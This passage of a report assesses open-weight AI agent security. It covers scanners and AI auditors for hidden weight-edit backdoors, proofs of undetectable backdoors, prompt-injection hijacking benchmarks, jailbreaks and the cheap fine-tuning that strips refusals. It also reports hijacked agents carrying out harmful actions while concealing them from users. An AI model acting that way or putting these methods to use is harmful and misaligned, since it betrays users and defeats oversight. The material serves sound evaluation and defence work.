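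Microsoft acknowledges that the scanner works best when the trigger always produces the same response. It works less well on a backdoor that makes a model write insecure code, because the flaws differ each time. It would probably also work less well on Lazarus. The scanner begins by recovering the examples from which a model learned its backdoor, but Lazarus sets the weights almost directly and may leave few examples to recover.

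Zeng and colleagues also used two AI models, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, to look for the edits the team had made. The models had up to two hours to examine each of 217 sets of weights, with no clean original for comparison, no hint of the trigger and no description of the attack. They could judge each set edited or clean, or give no decision.

| Auditor | Weights examined | Judged edited | Judged clean | No decision |
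|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 114 edited | 83 | 0 | 31 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 103 clean | 1 | 0 | 102 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 114 edited | 64 | 47 | 3 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 103 clean | 2 | 96 | 5 |

GPT-6 Astra found more of the edits than Claude Opus 5.5 but never declared a model clean, so a shop could use it only to reject models. Claude Opus 5.5 did approve models, including 47 that contained a backdoor. Both auditors raised very few false alarms, so a warning from either is worth investigating.

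The researchers then combined the auditors' methods with their own knowledge of how Lazarus works to build an automatic detector. Among other things, it checks whether a neuron's weights are unusually large and whether they favour a particular token. On a separate group of models, it flagged 32 of 35 edited models (91.4%) and 3 of 31 clean ones (9.7%).

That false-alarm rate would be a serious problem on a platform with many models. Suppose 100 of 100,000 uploaded models contain such a backdoor. The detector would flag about 91 of them, along with almost 9,700 clean models, so fewer than one warning in 100 would be right. The true false-alarm rate is also uncertain, because it was measured on only 31 clean models, and could plausibly be as low as 2% or as high as 26%. A platform could still use the detector to choose which models to give a slower, more expensive audit.

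All the edited models in these tests were variations on three originals, and all contained Lazarus backdoors. The results provide little evidence about backdoors planted through poisoned data, or about an attacker who knows how the detector works and adjusts the edit to avoid it. Still, they support the argument that outsiders who have the weights can find faults.

### Comparison with the original weights

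The most reliable way to find an edit is to compare the model with the version its developer released. If the online shop wants an exact copy, it can check the developer's signature or compare the two files, and either check would expose a Lazarus edit.

The comparison is harder if the shop wants a version that someone has fine-tuned or compressed, because many weights will differ for innocent reasons. Zeng and colleagues recommend looking at the pattern of changes, since honest fine-tuning usually makes small changes throughout the model, whereas Lazarus makes large changes to a few neurons. This would catch a simple Lazarus edit, but probably not the backdoors that Syros and colleagues planted by fine-tuning. For those, a comparison would show only that someone had fine-tuned the model, which the publisher had already said.

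Dimitris Papailiopoulos, one of the Lazarus researchers, said that "no scan can prove beyond any doubt that a model is safe". In *Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents*, Pogorelec (2026) quotes him as saying that reliable detection requires the original, unmodified weights. But those weights help only if they are clean. If the original developer planted the trigger, the official release already contains it, and a downloaded copy will match that release perfectly. Neither the match nor a valid signature would reveal the backdoor.

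Even an honest developer could release an agent with a hidden trigger. An employee could change the weights before release, or the developer could unknowingly train on poisoned web pages. A developer with good records might catch the employee's change by comparing the release with earlier saved copies, but this would not reveal poison that was in the training data from the beginning, because the developer would have no clean copy to compare against.

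The online shop can therefore rule out many attackers with little effort by downloading an official release, checking that the weights and chat template match the developer's, and avoiding altered copies from strangers. Most of the attacks in these experiments could then reach it only through the developer. To guard against those, it has to rely on scanners, outside auditors, and limits on what the agent can do.

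### What mathematics says about undetectable backdoors

Better scanners may not solve the problem. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022), Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues proved that a dishonest trainer can plant backdoors that no practical test will find. They assumed, as modern cryptographers do, that certain mathematical problems take far too long to solve. They studied classifiers, which sort inputs into categories, for example loan applications into approvals and refusals.

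Their first result concerns a tester who can only send inputs and read the answers. The trainer builds the backdoor so that the model misbehaves only when the input contains a valid digital signature. The trainer holds the secret key and can add a signature to any input by changing it slightly. A tester without the key would have to forge a signature to find even one input that triggers the backdoor. If forging signatures is impractical, the tester has no practical way to find the backdoor, however many tests they run.

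This is a problem for customers of closed models, who can only send prompts. Someone with the weights might do better by noticing the part of the model that checks signatures. For certain simple kinds of network, however, the researchers' second result is a way to plant a backdoor so that even an inspector with all the weights and the training data cannot tell the model from an honestly trained one. The trainer secretly chooses the random numbers used in training so that they look random but contain a hidden pattern.

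The second proof shows that no general scanner is guaranteed to find every backdoor in every kind of model, so a clean scan can never completely rule out a backdoor. The proof does not apply to today's large language models, which have a different structure and a far more complicated training process. It also does not imply that real backdoors are undetectable. Two AI auditors and a simple detector often found traces that Lazarus left.

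Comparing the model with an original would not help against the attacker in these proofs, because that attacker trained the model and no clean version exists. A buyer would need evidence about the training, such as the cryptographic proofs of training that researchers are still developing. Those proofs would also have to show that the developer chose its random numbers fairly.

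## Are open-weight agents easier to hijack through the data they read?

Most open-weight models that researchers have tested are easier to hijack than the best closed models. However, some closed models do worse than some open ones, and most of the tests can't show whether openness is the cause. The question matters to the online shop because anyone with an email account can try to hijack its support agent, whereas a backdoor has to be in the model before the shop installs it.

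Suppose an attacker emails the shop about a late parcel and includes a fake note from the shop's technical staff, telling the agent to send recent orders to an outside address. The model receives this email in the same stream of text as the shop's own instructions. The program around the model can label the email as a customer's, but the label is also just text, and it only works if the model has learned to ignore commands that appear below it. Training makes the model more likely to ignore them but doesn't guarantee it, so researchers measure how often an agent follows such commands.

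### How a hijacking test works

Testers build a simulated workplace with a mailbox, calendar and files, and give the agent an ordinary task, such as summarising the day's email. They plant an instruction in one of the items the agent will read, telling it to do something the user would not want, such as sending a security code to a stranger. The attack succeeds if the agent follows the instruction. The testers repeat this with other tasks and planted instructions, then report the attack success rate.

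The measured hijacking rate depends heavily on which attacks the testers try. CAISI tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet in AgentDojo, a public set of simulated environments from researchers at ETH Zurich, and published the results in January 2025. The strongest existing attack succeeded 11% of the time. CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute then wrote new attacks for that model, and the best succeeded 81% of the time. They developed the attacks on one set of tasks and tested them on another, so the increase did not come from fitting the attacks to the test. The new attacks also worked in three environments they were not designed for.

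The lesson also applies to newer models, which may score well against published attacks because their developers trained them on similar ones. Testing with attacks adapted to the model is closer to what a determined attacker would do than testing with published attacks, which shows how the model would fare against a careless one.

### CAISI's tests of DeepSeek and GLM-5.2

In September 2025, CAISI published a comparison of three open-weight models from the Chinese company DeepSeek (R1, R1-0528 and V3.1) with four American models (GPT-5, GPT-5-mini, gpt-oss and Claude Opus 4). Agents built on R1-0528, the most secure of the DeepSeek models, were on average 12 times more likely than the American frontier models to follow malicious instructions. In simulations, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and gave away login details. Ticong (2025) reports in *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier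 to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* that when the attacker's goal was to obtain two-factor login codes, R1 tried to send them out in 37% of tests, compared with 4% for the American models.

These results are strong evidence that DeepSeek's 2025 models were easy to hijack, but much weaker evidence about open-weight models in general, because CAISI's published summary averages the one open American model, gpt-oss, with three closed ones. If gpt-oss had resisted hijacking as well as GPT-5, openness would be a poor explanation for DeepSeek's weakness.

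Researchers have since tested newer models, though not always for hijacking. CAISI (2026) evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026 but reported only on its abilities and cost. In July, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) focused on how well Moonshot AI's model could hack.

CAISI's July 2026 assessment of GLM-5.2 did test for hijacking, and the results were much better than DeepSeek's. None of the 31 publicly available attacks that CAISI collected hijacked GLM-5.2. CAISI hid the attacks in emails, calendar events and documents, and tested four different attacker goals. For each model, goal and channel, it chose the attack that worked best on a set of practice scenarios, then measured that attack on new ones.

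CAISI also ran an automated system that searches for attacks tailored to each model, and recorded how the success rate of the best attack rose as the system tried more candidates. GLM-5.2 withstood more attempts than the other open-weight models CAISI tested, but fewer than the American closed ones. This test covered only one attacker goal and one channel, with five runs. The models might rank differently with another goal, since success rates varied widely between goals in CAISI's 2025 experiments. Withstanding more attempts also protects an open-weight model less than a closed one, because an attacker can make the failed attempts on a private copy.

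GLM-5.2 and the DeepSeek models performed so differently that a shop should check the results for a particular model rather than judge it by its openness or country of origin.

### Attacks from the public

A large crowd of attackers may think of attacks that CAISI's small group of testers would not. The security company Gray Swan ran a public competition with $40,000 in prizes, in which attackers succeeded against each of 13 leading models at least once. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports that 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts, of which 8,648 succeeded.

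The scenarios covered agents that use business tools, write code or operate a computer screen. In most of them, an attack counted as successful only if the agent carried out the harmful action and gave no sign of it in its final message. For example, if the shop's agent forwarded a customer's record and then mentioned this to the staff, the attack would have failed. The shop therefore can't rely on its agent's replies to reveal a hijacking.

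Attacks succeeded least often against Claude Opus 4.5 (0.5%) and most often against Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro (8.5%), both closed models. The rate for Moonshot AI's open-weight Kimi K2 was 4.8%. If every attempt had the same independent chance of success, an attacker would need about 26 attempts for a 90% chance of hijacking Gemini 2.5 Pro and about 460 for Claude Opus 4.5.

An attacker's chance of success depends on the goal. In the final results, participants successfully attacked Claude Opus 4.5 in only 13 of the 37 scenarios, so for many goals even several thousand attempts might not have been enough. They successfully attacked Gemini 2.5 Pro and the open-weight DeepSeek V3.1 in every scenario that included those models.

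Dziemian and colleagues treat their rates as an upper bound for attacks that get a single chance, because participants could see the agent's conversation and knew exactly which action they had to cause. A stranger writing to the shop would have to guess both. The comparison between models is also imperfect, because participants chose which models to attack and the organisers switched off step-by-step reasoning for most models but not for Kimi K2, Gemini 2.5 Pro or Claude Haiku 4.5. Reasoning seems to have made Kimi K2 slightly more resistant. When the researchers later ran a collection of successful attacks against it, 30% worked with reasoning on and 35% with it off.

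The models in these results are about a year old. According to *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), Gray Swan has held the competition several more times, most recently in August 2026.

### Does openness or size predict safety?

The benchmark *AgentCanary* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) allows a more direct comparison because it includes eight open-weight and four closed models. It gives the agents working tools on isolated computers stocked with invented emails, web pages and bank accounts. In one task, the user asks for a summary of an email about a holiday, and the email contains hidden instructions to find bank credentials and send out account statements.

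The researchers ran 181 tasks of this kind, phrasing the hidden instruction in three ways. Presenting the instruction as high priority was much more effective than the other two phrasings against most of the open-weight models. The table gives the share of tasks that ended in an unsafe outcome.

| Model | Weights | High-priority phrasing | The other two phrasings |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | Closed | 0.0% | 0.0% and 1.1% |
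| Claude Opus 4.6 | Closed | 0.0% | 0.6% and 0.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Closed | 4.4% | 3.3% and 3.9% |
| Qwen3.6-Plus | Closed | 7.2% | 0.6% and 1.7% |
| GLM-5 | Open | 9.4% | 1.1% and 2.2% |
| Kimi-K2.5 | Open | 13.8% | 3.3% and 6.1% |
| Qwen3.5-122B | Open | 21.0% | 2.2% and 3.3% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | Open | 24.9% | 0.6% and 2.2% |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | Open | 26.0% | 1.1% and 2.8% |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Open | 27.1% | 5.0% and 10.5% |
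| GLM-4.7-Flash | Open | 37.0% | 20.4% and 30.4% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | Open | 39.2% | 7.2% and 10.5% |

With the high-priority phrasing, every closed model did better than every open one, and the average unsafe rate was about 3% for closed models and 25% for open ones. With the other two phrasings, the groups overlapped, and several open models did better than Claude Sonnet 4.5. A tester who used only those two phrasings might have concluded that openness made little difference.

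Age does not fully explain the gap. Claude Sonnet 4.5 came out in 2025 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro in 2026, yet the high-priority attack succeeded about nine times as often against DeepSeek-V4-Pro, the newer model. Size does not explain it either. The three open Qwen3.5 models have 35, 122 and 397 billion weights, and this attack succeeded least often against the 122-billion-weight model. Li and colleagues did find that larger Qwen models were safer across the whole benchmark, which also covers harmful requests from users, poisoned add-ons and mistakes that no attacker caused. They concluded that size helps but is not enough.

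One weakness of the study is that Claude Opus 4.6, the model that ranked first overall, also judged every run, including its own. The researchers chose it as the judge because its judgements agreed most closely with people's in a small trial. Favouritism could have raised its own score, but would not obviously explain why the other three closed models also did well.

An agent can also read a planted instruction in its own stored notes. If the shop's agent keeps notes about customers, one successful attack could leave an instruction there for later. A model that ignores an instruction in a suspicious email may still follow it when it appears in the notes. Li and colleagues tested agents whose memory already contained a harmful rule. Claude Opus 4.6 did something unsafe in 3.8% of these tasks, but GPT-5.4 did so in 38.5%, almost the same as the best open model, MiniMax-M2.5, at 39.1%.

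Another benchmark, *ForesightSafety-SAGE* (Jia, Tong and colleagues, 2026), gives less support to the idea that open models are less safe. It tested 12 models in 1,072 scenarios, and on average the agents behaved unsafely 47.1% of the time. The open-weight Llama-3.3-70B did worst, at over 80%, but two closed models, Doubao-Seed-1.6 and Gemini-2.5-Flash, exceeded 70%. The open-weight GLM-5.1 did better than every model except the two from Anthropic. Jia and colleagues concluded that openness alone does not explain how safe a model is.

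This benchmark measures something broader than hijacking. The pressure to misbehave comes mainly from the user's messages, not from hidden text in an email. In one scenario, a user urges the agent to close a building permit although the records show that a fire inspection is still outstanding. Such pressure matters to a shop whose agent talks to customers. But a model that resists pressure from users might still obey an instruction in a document, and the reverse is also possible.

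Earlier results also show how much the ranking depends on the test. *OpenAgentSafety* (Vijayvargiya, Soni and colleagues, 2025) gave agents office tasks that sometimes involved a manipulative colleague or a malicious user. In tasks where the agent reached the risky step, two open DeepSeek models acted unsafely about 62% and 63% of the time, between the closed models GPT-5 (53%) and o3-mini (73%). One of the DeepSeek models, R1, did far worse than the American models in CAISI's hijacking tests.

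Some comparisons probably exaggerate the gap between open-weight and closed models. *When the Spec Sheet Lies* (2026) tested attacks hidden in documents, which succeeded 84% to 90% of the time on three open-weight models, 56% on GPT-4o and 11% on Claude Sonnet 5. But the open-weight models were years old and had only 7 or 8 billion parameters, so the results are little help in choosing between Claude Sonnet 5 and one of the strongest open-weight models.

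### Three possible causes

Open models might be easier to hijack because their developers train them less thoroughly to ignore planted instructions, because they run without the filters that providers put around closed models, or because attackers can tune their attacks on a private copy. Better training would protect everyone who downloads the next version, and deployers can add their own filters, but nobody can recall a copy that an attacker has already downloaded.

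The competition gives the clearest evidence about how training affects robustness. Dziemian and colleagues asked providers to switch off any filters around their models, so the remaining differences should come mostly from the models themselves. Attackers also probably gained little from having private copies of the open models, because the competition website hid the models' names. The open models were still generally less robust than the Claude and GPT models. Training must also vary a lot among closed models, since Gemini 2.5 Pro did worst of all. Ability was a poor guide to robustness. Models' scores on a difficult science test correlated only weakly with their attack success rates (−0.31), and with only 13 models that correlation could easily have arisen by chance.

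Openness might contribute indirectly to weaker training. The provider of a closed model can study the attacks that real users send and train the next version to resist them, whereas the developer of an open model can't see attacks on copies running on other people's servers. Gray Swan's competition partly makes up for this by giving the participating labs data on attacks against open-weight models as well as their own. Some developers of open models may also spend less on security. The published tests can't distinguish between these explanations.

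CAISI's assessment of GLM-5.2 cannot show whether the gap in resistance to hijacking came from the models' training or from filters, because only the American closed models ran with system-level safeguards. GLM-5.2 might have resisted hijacking as well as a closed model if CAISI had tested both behind the same filter.

Li and colleagues tested how much filters help by adding three open-source defences to five open-weight models. Two of the defences generally raised the models' overall safety scores by about 2 to 8 points out of 100, though one of these slightly lowered GLM-5's score. The third made almost no difference on average. Shield, one of the three, reduced GLM-5's unsafe rate under the high-priority phrasing from 9.4% to 5.0%, but it also reduced the share of ordinary tasks the agent completed from 96.1% to 85.1%. Missing filters could therefore explain part of the gap, and perhaps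 a larger part if closed providers have better filters than these free ones.

An agent's safety also depends on the program that connects the model to its tools. In a separate comparison, Li and colleagues ran the eight open models in three of these programs on the same tasks. DeepSeek-V4-Pro scored 59.0 out of 100 for safety in one program and 43.8 in another, partly because the second program's stricter permission rules made more of the model's tool calls fail. GLM-5 did better in the program where DeepSeek-V4-Pro did worst. A deployer that changes this program should therefore retest its agent, even if it keeps the same model.

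None of these studies measured how much a private copy of the model helps an attacker. CAISI's automated search came closest, since it tailored attacks to each model. But CAISI reached the American closed models through their providers' services, so the search must have been able to work by sending attacks and reading the responses. CAISI's results therefore don't show how much faster an attacker could succeed by also using the weights, for example to calculate which words would make the harmful action more likely.

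A better experiment would give two equally skilled teams the same open-weight target. One team would get the weights and unlimited private attempts, and the other would get an ordinary monitored account with limited attempts. Both would then attack a fresh copy of the agent, and any difference in their success would come from open access rather than the model's training. Until someone runs this experiment, the advantage of rehearsing attacks is plausible, but nobody knows how large it is.

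### Do attacks on open models work on closed ones?

If attacks developed on open models also worked on closed ones, open release would endanger businesses that never use an open model. Dziemian and colleagues tested whether attacks carry over between models by trying each of 2,679 successful attacks from the competition on the other models.

Attacks that had beaten Qwen3 VL 235B, an open-weight model from Alibaba, rarely worked on the most robust closed models. None succeeded against Claude Opus 4.5 and 1% succeeded against Claude Sonnet 4.5, compared with 25% to 64% against more vulnerable models. Only 44 attacks in the collection had beaten Claude Opus 4.5, but they succeeded 44% to 81% of the time on every other model. The researchers suggest that attacks on weak models rely on simple tricks, whereas an attack that gets past strong safety training exploits a flaw that many models share.

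So some closed models are much better protected than others. The whole collection of attacks, most of which came from attacks on less robust models, succeeded 2.5% of the time against Claude Opus 4.5, 45% against Gemini 2.5 Pro and 51% against Amazon's closed Nova 1 Premier. The rate was 16% for Google's next model, Gemini 3 Pro. A business using one of the weaker closed models could be vulnerable to attacks that someone had practised on an open model.

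The shop with an open-weight agent faces the opposite problem, because someone who discovers an attack on a leading closed model may be able to use it against the shop without downloading the shop's model. One family of nearly identical attacks worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models. Keeping the weights of the shop's model private would not have stopped an attacker who had these attacks.

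These results are limited because most of the attacks got only one try on each model, and an attack that works once may fail the next time. Participants could also adapt an attack from one model to another during the competition, which might make attacks seem to transfer more easily than they do. More importantly, people found these attacks by trial and error through a website, so the competition does not show whether hijacking attacks calculated from an open model's weights would work on today's closed models. In the 2023 experiment, strings generated from open models' weights also worked on GPT-4, but those strings were jailbreaks, and the models are now obsolete.

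The pattern also suggests that as open models become more secure, they could become more useful for practising attacks on closed models. Qwen3 VL was a poor substitute for Claude because attacks that worked on it failed on Claude. An attack that gets past a more robust open model, such as GLM-5.2, might have a better chance of working on a closed one. GLM-5.2 came out after the competition paper, so the paper's transfer experiments could not test this.

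## Do safeguards survive once the weights can be downloaded?

Unlike a hijacker, who has to trick someone else's agent, a person who downloads the weights to misuse them can change the agent directly, so the only safeguards left are those inside the weights. Developers can either train a model to refuse requests it is able to carry out or keep it from learning the dangerous skill at all. Anyone who holds the weights can easily remove the refusals. Keeping the skill out has worked better in experiments, but researchers have tested this on few skills.

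The two kinds of safeguard also protect different people. The online shop relies on refusals when a customer asks its support agent for another customer's address. Removing virology papers from the training data would not prevent that leak, because giving out an address takes no special knowledge. Removing the papers might help protect people whom the owner of a private copy wants to harm.

### Why the owner of a copy can undo refusals

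Training a model to refuse is short compared with the main training that gives it most of its abilities. It changes when the model uses a skill but leaves the skill mostly intact. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) quotes earlier researchers who called such changes a "wrapper" around abilities that remain. Anyone with the weights can train the model further to stop it refusing, and has to reverse only the short final part of its training.

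OpenAI tried removing the refusals from its own open-weight model, gpt-oss, before releasing it. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) report in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* that refusals of unsafe requests fell to nearly 0%, and that the model could still perform as well on benchmarks such as a test of difficult science questions. An attacker who removes the refusals therefore doesn't have to accept a much weaker model.

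Researchers have tried to make safety training harder to undo. According to O'Brien and colleagues, most methods have struggled to withstand more than a few dozen steps of hostile fine-tuning, where a step is one update of the weights. Their own attacks on a model with 6.9 billion weights lasted 10,000 steps and took about 17 hours on two Nvidia H200 chips. That would cost about $100 if each chip rents for $3 an hour.

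Removing refusals from the strongest models costs more because each step takes more computing. The House committees' November 2026 report puts the cost of stripping safeguards at a few thousand dollars. *Open weights, no brakes* (Vonk, 2026) gives about $1,200 for Z.ai's GLM-5.3. Both figures are only rough magnitudes, since the cost depends on the model's size and on how much of its ability the attacker wants to keep. Someone who downloads an already altered copy pays nothing for the alteration.

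Safeguards can also disappear by accident. O'Brien and colleagues tested circuit breaking, a method applied after the main training that scrambles a model's internal processing of harmful text. When they fine-tuned the protected models on ordinary Wikipedia articles, the protection quickly stopped working. A shop that fine-tunes its model on old customer emails should therefore retest the model's refusals afterwards, even if every email was harmless.

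### Getting past refusals with prompts alone

Many attackers don't need to alter the model. When CAISI tested DeepSeek's models with a common jailbreak in 2025, R1-0528 answered 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models.

A newer DeepSeek model did no better in a different test. *Security Stress Test* (Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine, 2026) describes an evaluation by the research organisation FAR.AI, in which DeepSeek-V4-Pro refused every direct request for help with weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and terrorism. The testers then tried three jailbreaks, which succeeded 98% to 100% of the time in every domain. The one that needed the most work took about two and a half hours. Another, a public jailbreak written for an earlier DeepSeek model, worked unchanged. The jailbroken model kept nearly all of its ability in biology, chemistry and coding.

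Struppek and colleagues made all these attacks through DeepSeek's own online service, so they did not need the weights. A closed model with equally poor safety training would presumably have failed too. Openness matters more once the jailbreak is public, because DeepSeek can block it only on its own service.

GLM-5.2 did better against jailbreaks. CAISI gave it 30 hacking requests, each with a clearly stated malicious or unauthorised purpose. It refused most of them, even when the testers used the most effective of 30 public jailbreaks, and the jailbreaks often made its answers less detailed. But it never refused during ten longer tasks, in each of which an agent had up to 300 turns to write working code that exploited a known flaw in Chrome's JavaScript engine.

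The two results are compatible because the ten tasks did not mention a harmful purpose. Security staff also build exploits, to find out how serious a flaw is and whether a repair works. Defenders can't use a model that refuses all such work, but if it refuses only when users admit to bad intentions, attackers can hide them.

In July 2026, UK AISI and CAISI found the same weakness in Moonshot AI's Kimi K3, whose safeguards did not stop it from attempting to develop exploits or attack a simulated company network. Attackers who want help with hacking may therefore gain little by removing refusals, because some of the strongest open models already comply with such requests.

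Refusals seem to matter more in biology, where a question can be sensitive even when the user states no purpose. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 answered sensitive biological questions less often than other Chinese models but much more often than American ones. The American models had their providers' filters switched on, which may explain part of that difference.

The same problem affects Anthropic's tests of GLM-5.3. Fasano and colleagues used simple techniques to get past its safeguards 64% to 100% of the time, while the same attacks failed against "safeguarded Claude models". Anthropic competes with Z.ai, and it compared a downloadable model with its own protected products. The result also doesn't show that GLM-5.3 refuses less reliably than GLM-5.2, because Anthropic and CAISI used different requests and attacks.

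### Keeping dangerous knowledge out of the model

O'Brien and colleagues tested the other kind of safeguard by filtering the training data to remove biology that could be relevant to weapons. Their filter first searched each document for suspicious terms, such as "pathogen". If a document contained at least two, they used a small language model to classify whether the content was really a concern. Filtering took less than 1% of the computing needed for training. In the strictest version, they skipped the language model and removed every document that the word search had flagged, about 8% of the main training set.

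They then trained models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch on 550 billion tokens, some with the filter and some without. They tested the models with harmless questions about related biology, because a test of actual weapon-making would be dangerous to publish. On the original four-choice test, always picking the longest answer would score 46%, compared with 25% for random guessing. So the researchers dropped questions that other models could answer from the choices alone, and added a harder version in which the model never saw the choices side by side.

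On the harder version, the filtered models scored about as well as chance, and their other abilities did not measurably decline. The researchers then fine-tuned the models on biology papers to teach them the missing subject, but they still showed substantial resistance after 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens. Earlier safeguards had failed with less than a tenth as much training. This is probably because an attacker can revive a skill that safety training has only suppressed, but has to teach a filtered model the subject from the beginning.

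A filtered model can still use information that someone gives it. The researchers wrote 1,000 questions based on the summaries of biology papers and put the relevant summary in front of the model. The filtered models then answered well. Circuit breaking had the opposite strengths, so the researchers combined the two:

| Safeguard | Hostile fine-tuning | Answer supplied in the text | Both attacks together |
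|---|---|---|---|
| Filtered training data | Resisted | Failed | Failed |
| Circuit breaking | Failed much sooner | Resisted | Failed |
| Both safeguards | Resisted | Resisted | Failed |

The middle column matters for agents because an agent with a web browser can look up what it never learned. O'Brien and colleagues reply that if a search finds the information, the user could have found it without the model. That is reasonable when the user needs only a single fact, but less reassuring when an agent can read fifty papers and combine them into a plan, which would save an unskilled user much of the work.

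The researchers also added false biology to the training data, hoping to confuse the model further. This did not clearly improve on filtering and often raised the filtered models' test scores. The researchers suspect that even false text made the models familiar enough with the subject to guess better.

*Deep Ignorance* is good evidence that filtering makes a model harder to misuse, but it doesn't show how much harder. Its models were small, answered short questions and did not act as agents. The attack was also small, using less than 0.1% as many tokens as the original training and costing perhaps $100. OpenAI's own study assumed an attacker with more than a million dollars to spend on computing, enough for about 10,000 such attacks. The results of *Deep Ignorance* don't show that a filtered model would withstand that attacker, who might also collect far more biology text.

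Partial filtering may achieve very little. OpenAI filtered hazardous material out of gpt-oss's training data and roughly halved the amount of text from several biology datasets. It then compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, a closed model of similar general ability trained on the full amount of that text, and found that the two performed similarly on biology tests once it had trained away their refusals. The same facts may appear in many documents, so a model that misses one can learn from another. Wallace and colleagues suggest that attackers might likewise gain little by simply adding the missing text back.

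### Moonshot's attempt to reduce hacking skill

While training Kimi K3.1 Pro, one of the strongest open-weight models, Moonshot AI found that the model's ability to exploit software flaws kept rising. Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, reports that the company traced the rise to security material mixed into its general data in the middle of training and to security tasks in the reinforcement learning that followed. In October 2026, Moonshot removed both and kept ordinary programming tasks.

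The company measured the effect on its own test, which used recently disclosed flaws in software such as the Linux kernel. An agent received the program, its source code and a short hint, and had to make the program run code of the agent's choosing. It had three attempts at each task. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, gives the results:

| Model | Tasks solved |
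|---|---|
| Kimi K3, the predecessor | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81.0% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open model | 85.7% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, trained without the cuts | 90.5% |

The cuts cancelled about a sixth of the improvement over Kimi K3. Allowing three attempts may make the effect look smaller than it was, because a model that fails once can still succeed later. If every attempt had the same independent chance of success, the cuts would have reduced that chance from about 54% to about 43%. This is only a rough guide because tasks differ in difficulty. An attacker with the lower chance can still try again.

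Moonshot said only that it aimed to avoid extending the hacking abilities of freely available models. By its own figures it succeeded, since DeepSeek's open model scored higher. But the released model is far better at hacking than the one it replaced, so Moonshot's rule allows the gradual build-up of risk that Bengio and colleagues warn about.

Filtering worked much better for O'Brien and colleagues, probably because they filtered from the start. Moonshot filtered late, in a model built on Kimi K3, which could already solve a third of the tasks. The subject probably mattered too. The biology test mostly asked for facts, and a model can't easily work out an obscure fact about a virus if it has never read it. Writing an exploit depends more on understanding how programs work. A model that learns to find and repair bugs in ordinary software also learns much of what it needs to attack that software,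 and no developer would remove programming from a coding agent's training.

Moonshot's comparison also covers only the model as released, so it does not show how quickly someone could restore the lost 9.5 points by fine-tuning the downloaded weights on security tasks. The model already solves most of the tasks, so an attacker might not bother to fine-tune it.

### Testing the most dangerous copy before release

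In OpenAI's study of gpt-oss, Wallace and colleagues tested tampered copies, as Casper and colleagues recommend. They played the part of an attacker with technical skill, good data and a seven-figure computing budget, but without the means to train such a model from scratch. They trained the larger gpt-oss model to stop refusing requests, then trained it to be as capable as possible in biology and, separately, in hacking. For biology, they gave it a web browser and specialist data. For hacking, they gave it a command line and 264 practice challenges from security competitions, and blocked websites that contained the solutions.

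The biology training raised the model's scores substantially, partly because the model stopped refusing. It still scored below o3, a closed OpenAI model, on three of OpenAI's four internal tests, and one point above it on the fourth. It performed about as well as o3 on further tests by the non-profit SecureBio. It remained worse than human experts at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures.

The hacking training hardly helped. The original gpt-oss had never refused a hacking test, so the training had no refusals to remove. Most of its failures came from general weaknesses, such as managing time badly and giving up on promising approaches. Neither the original nor the altered version completed any of the simulated network attacks without hints.

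According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company's Safety Advisory Group concluded that even the altered model did not reach the "High" level of risk in either field. In biology, a model reaches that level if it meaningfully helps novices create known biological threats. The study contributed to OpenAI's decision to publish the weights.

OpenAI was judging its own product, but its method was much more demanding than counting refusals. Wallace and colleagues used fairly simple tools and limited training data, and did not restore the documents they had filtered out, so a real attacker might get more from the model. On the other hand, they did not give rival open models the same harmful training, which would make gpt-oss look more dangerous by comparison than it was.

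A reassuring result can also become outdated as training methods and tools improve. OpenAI's result was reassuring partly because its model was not very capable to begin with. Wallace and colleagues warn that even small open models may eventually reach the High level, and that developers will then need new ways to release models safely. If a model is already dangerous before anyone alters it, worst-case testing can only confirm the danger.

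Few developers appear to have followed OpenAI's example, and Casper and colleagues knew of none. Chinese companies, which make many of the strongest open models, rarely publish safety results of any kind. China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026) reports that the research firm SemiAnalysis studied 857 releases from nine Chinese companies and found published safety results specific to the model for only 31. Only nine of those had results by launch. The companies may have run other tests privately.

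Moonshot's figures for Kimi K3.1 Pro are a welcome exception, and Maier proposes asking other developers for the same comparison. But Moonshot compared two versions it had trained itself and did not test what an attacker could turn the released version into. CAISI did not test this for GLM-5.2 either, because it evaluated the model only with its refusals in place.

### What filtering costs defenders

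Data that teaches a model to attack software also helps it defend software. When Moonshot reduced Kimi K3.1 Pro's ability to write exploits, it made the model less useful to security teams as well as criminals. Moonshot argues that open access helps defenders, such as those checking old code that rarely gets a security review. A stricter filter would hurt them more. During its July investigation, Hugging Face needed an open model that could interpret real attack commands, and a model that had never seen any would probably have been less useful.

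Filters also remove harmless material. In the last stage of training in *Deep Ignorance*, the word search flagged 9.4% of documents, and the second check cleared nearly half of those. A developer that relied on the word search alone would have discarded every flagged document, including ordinary science that a medical researcher might want the model to know. The small models in the study showed no general loss of ability, but they were tested on broad school-style questions, which might not reveal a loss in a specialised field.

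The developer of a closed model can partly avoid this drawback. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that it could train a model without the dangerous knowledge, then let trusted users connect the model to a database that contains it. This would work because filtered models can use information supplied to them. The same ability is a weakness in an open-weight model, because the developer cannot control who connects a downloaded copy to such a database.

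## How much does open release add to what attackers and defenders can already do?

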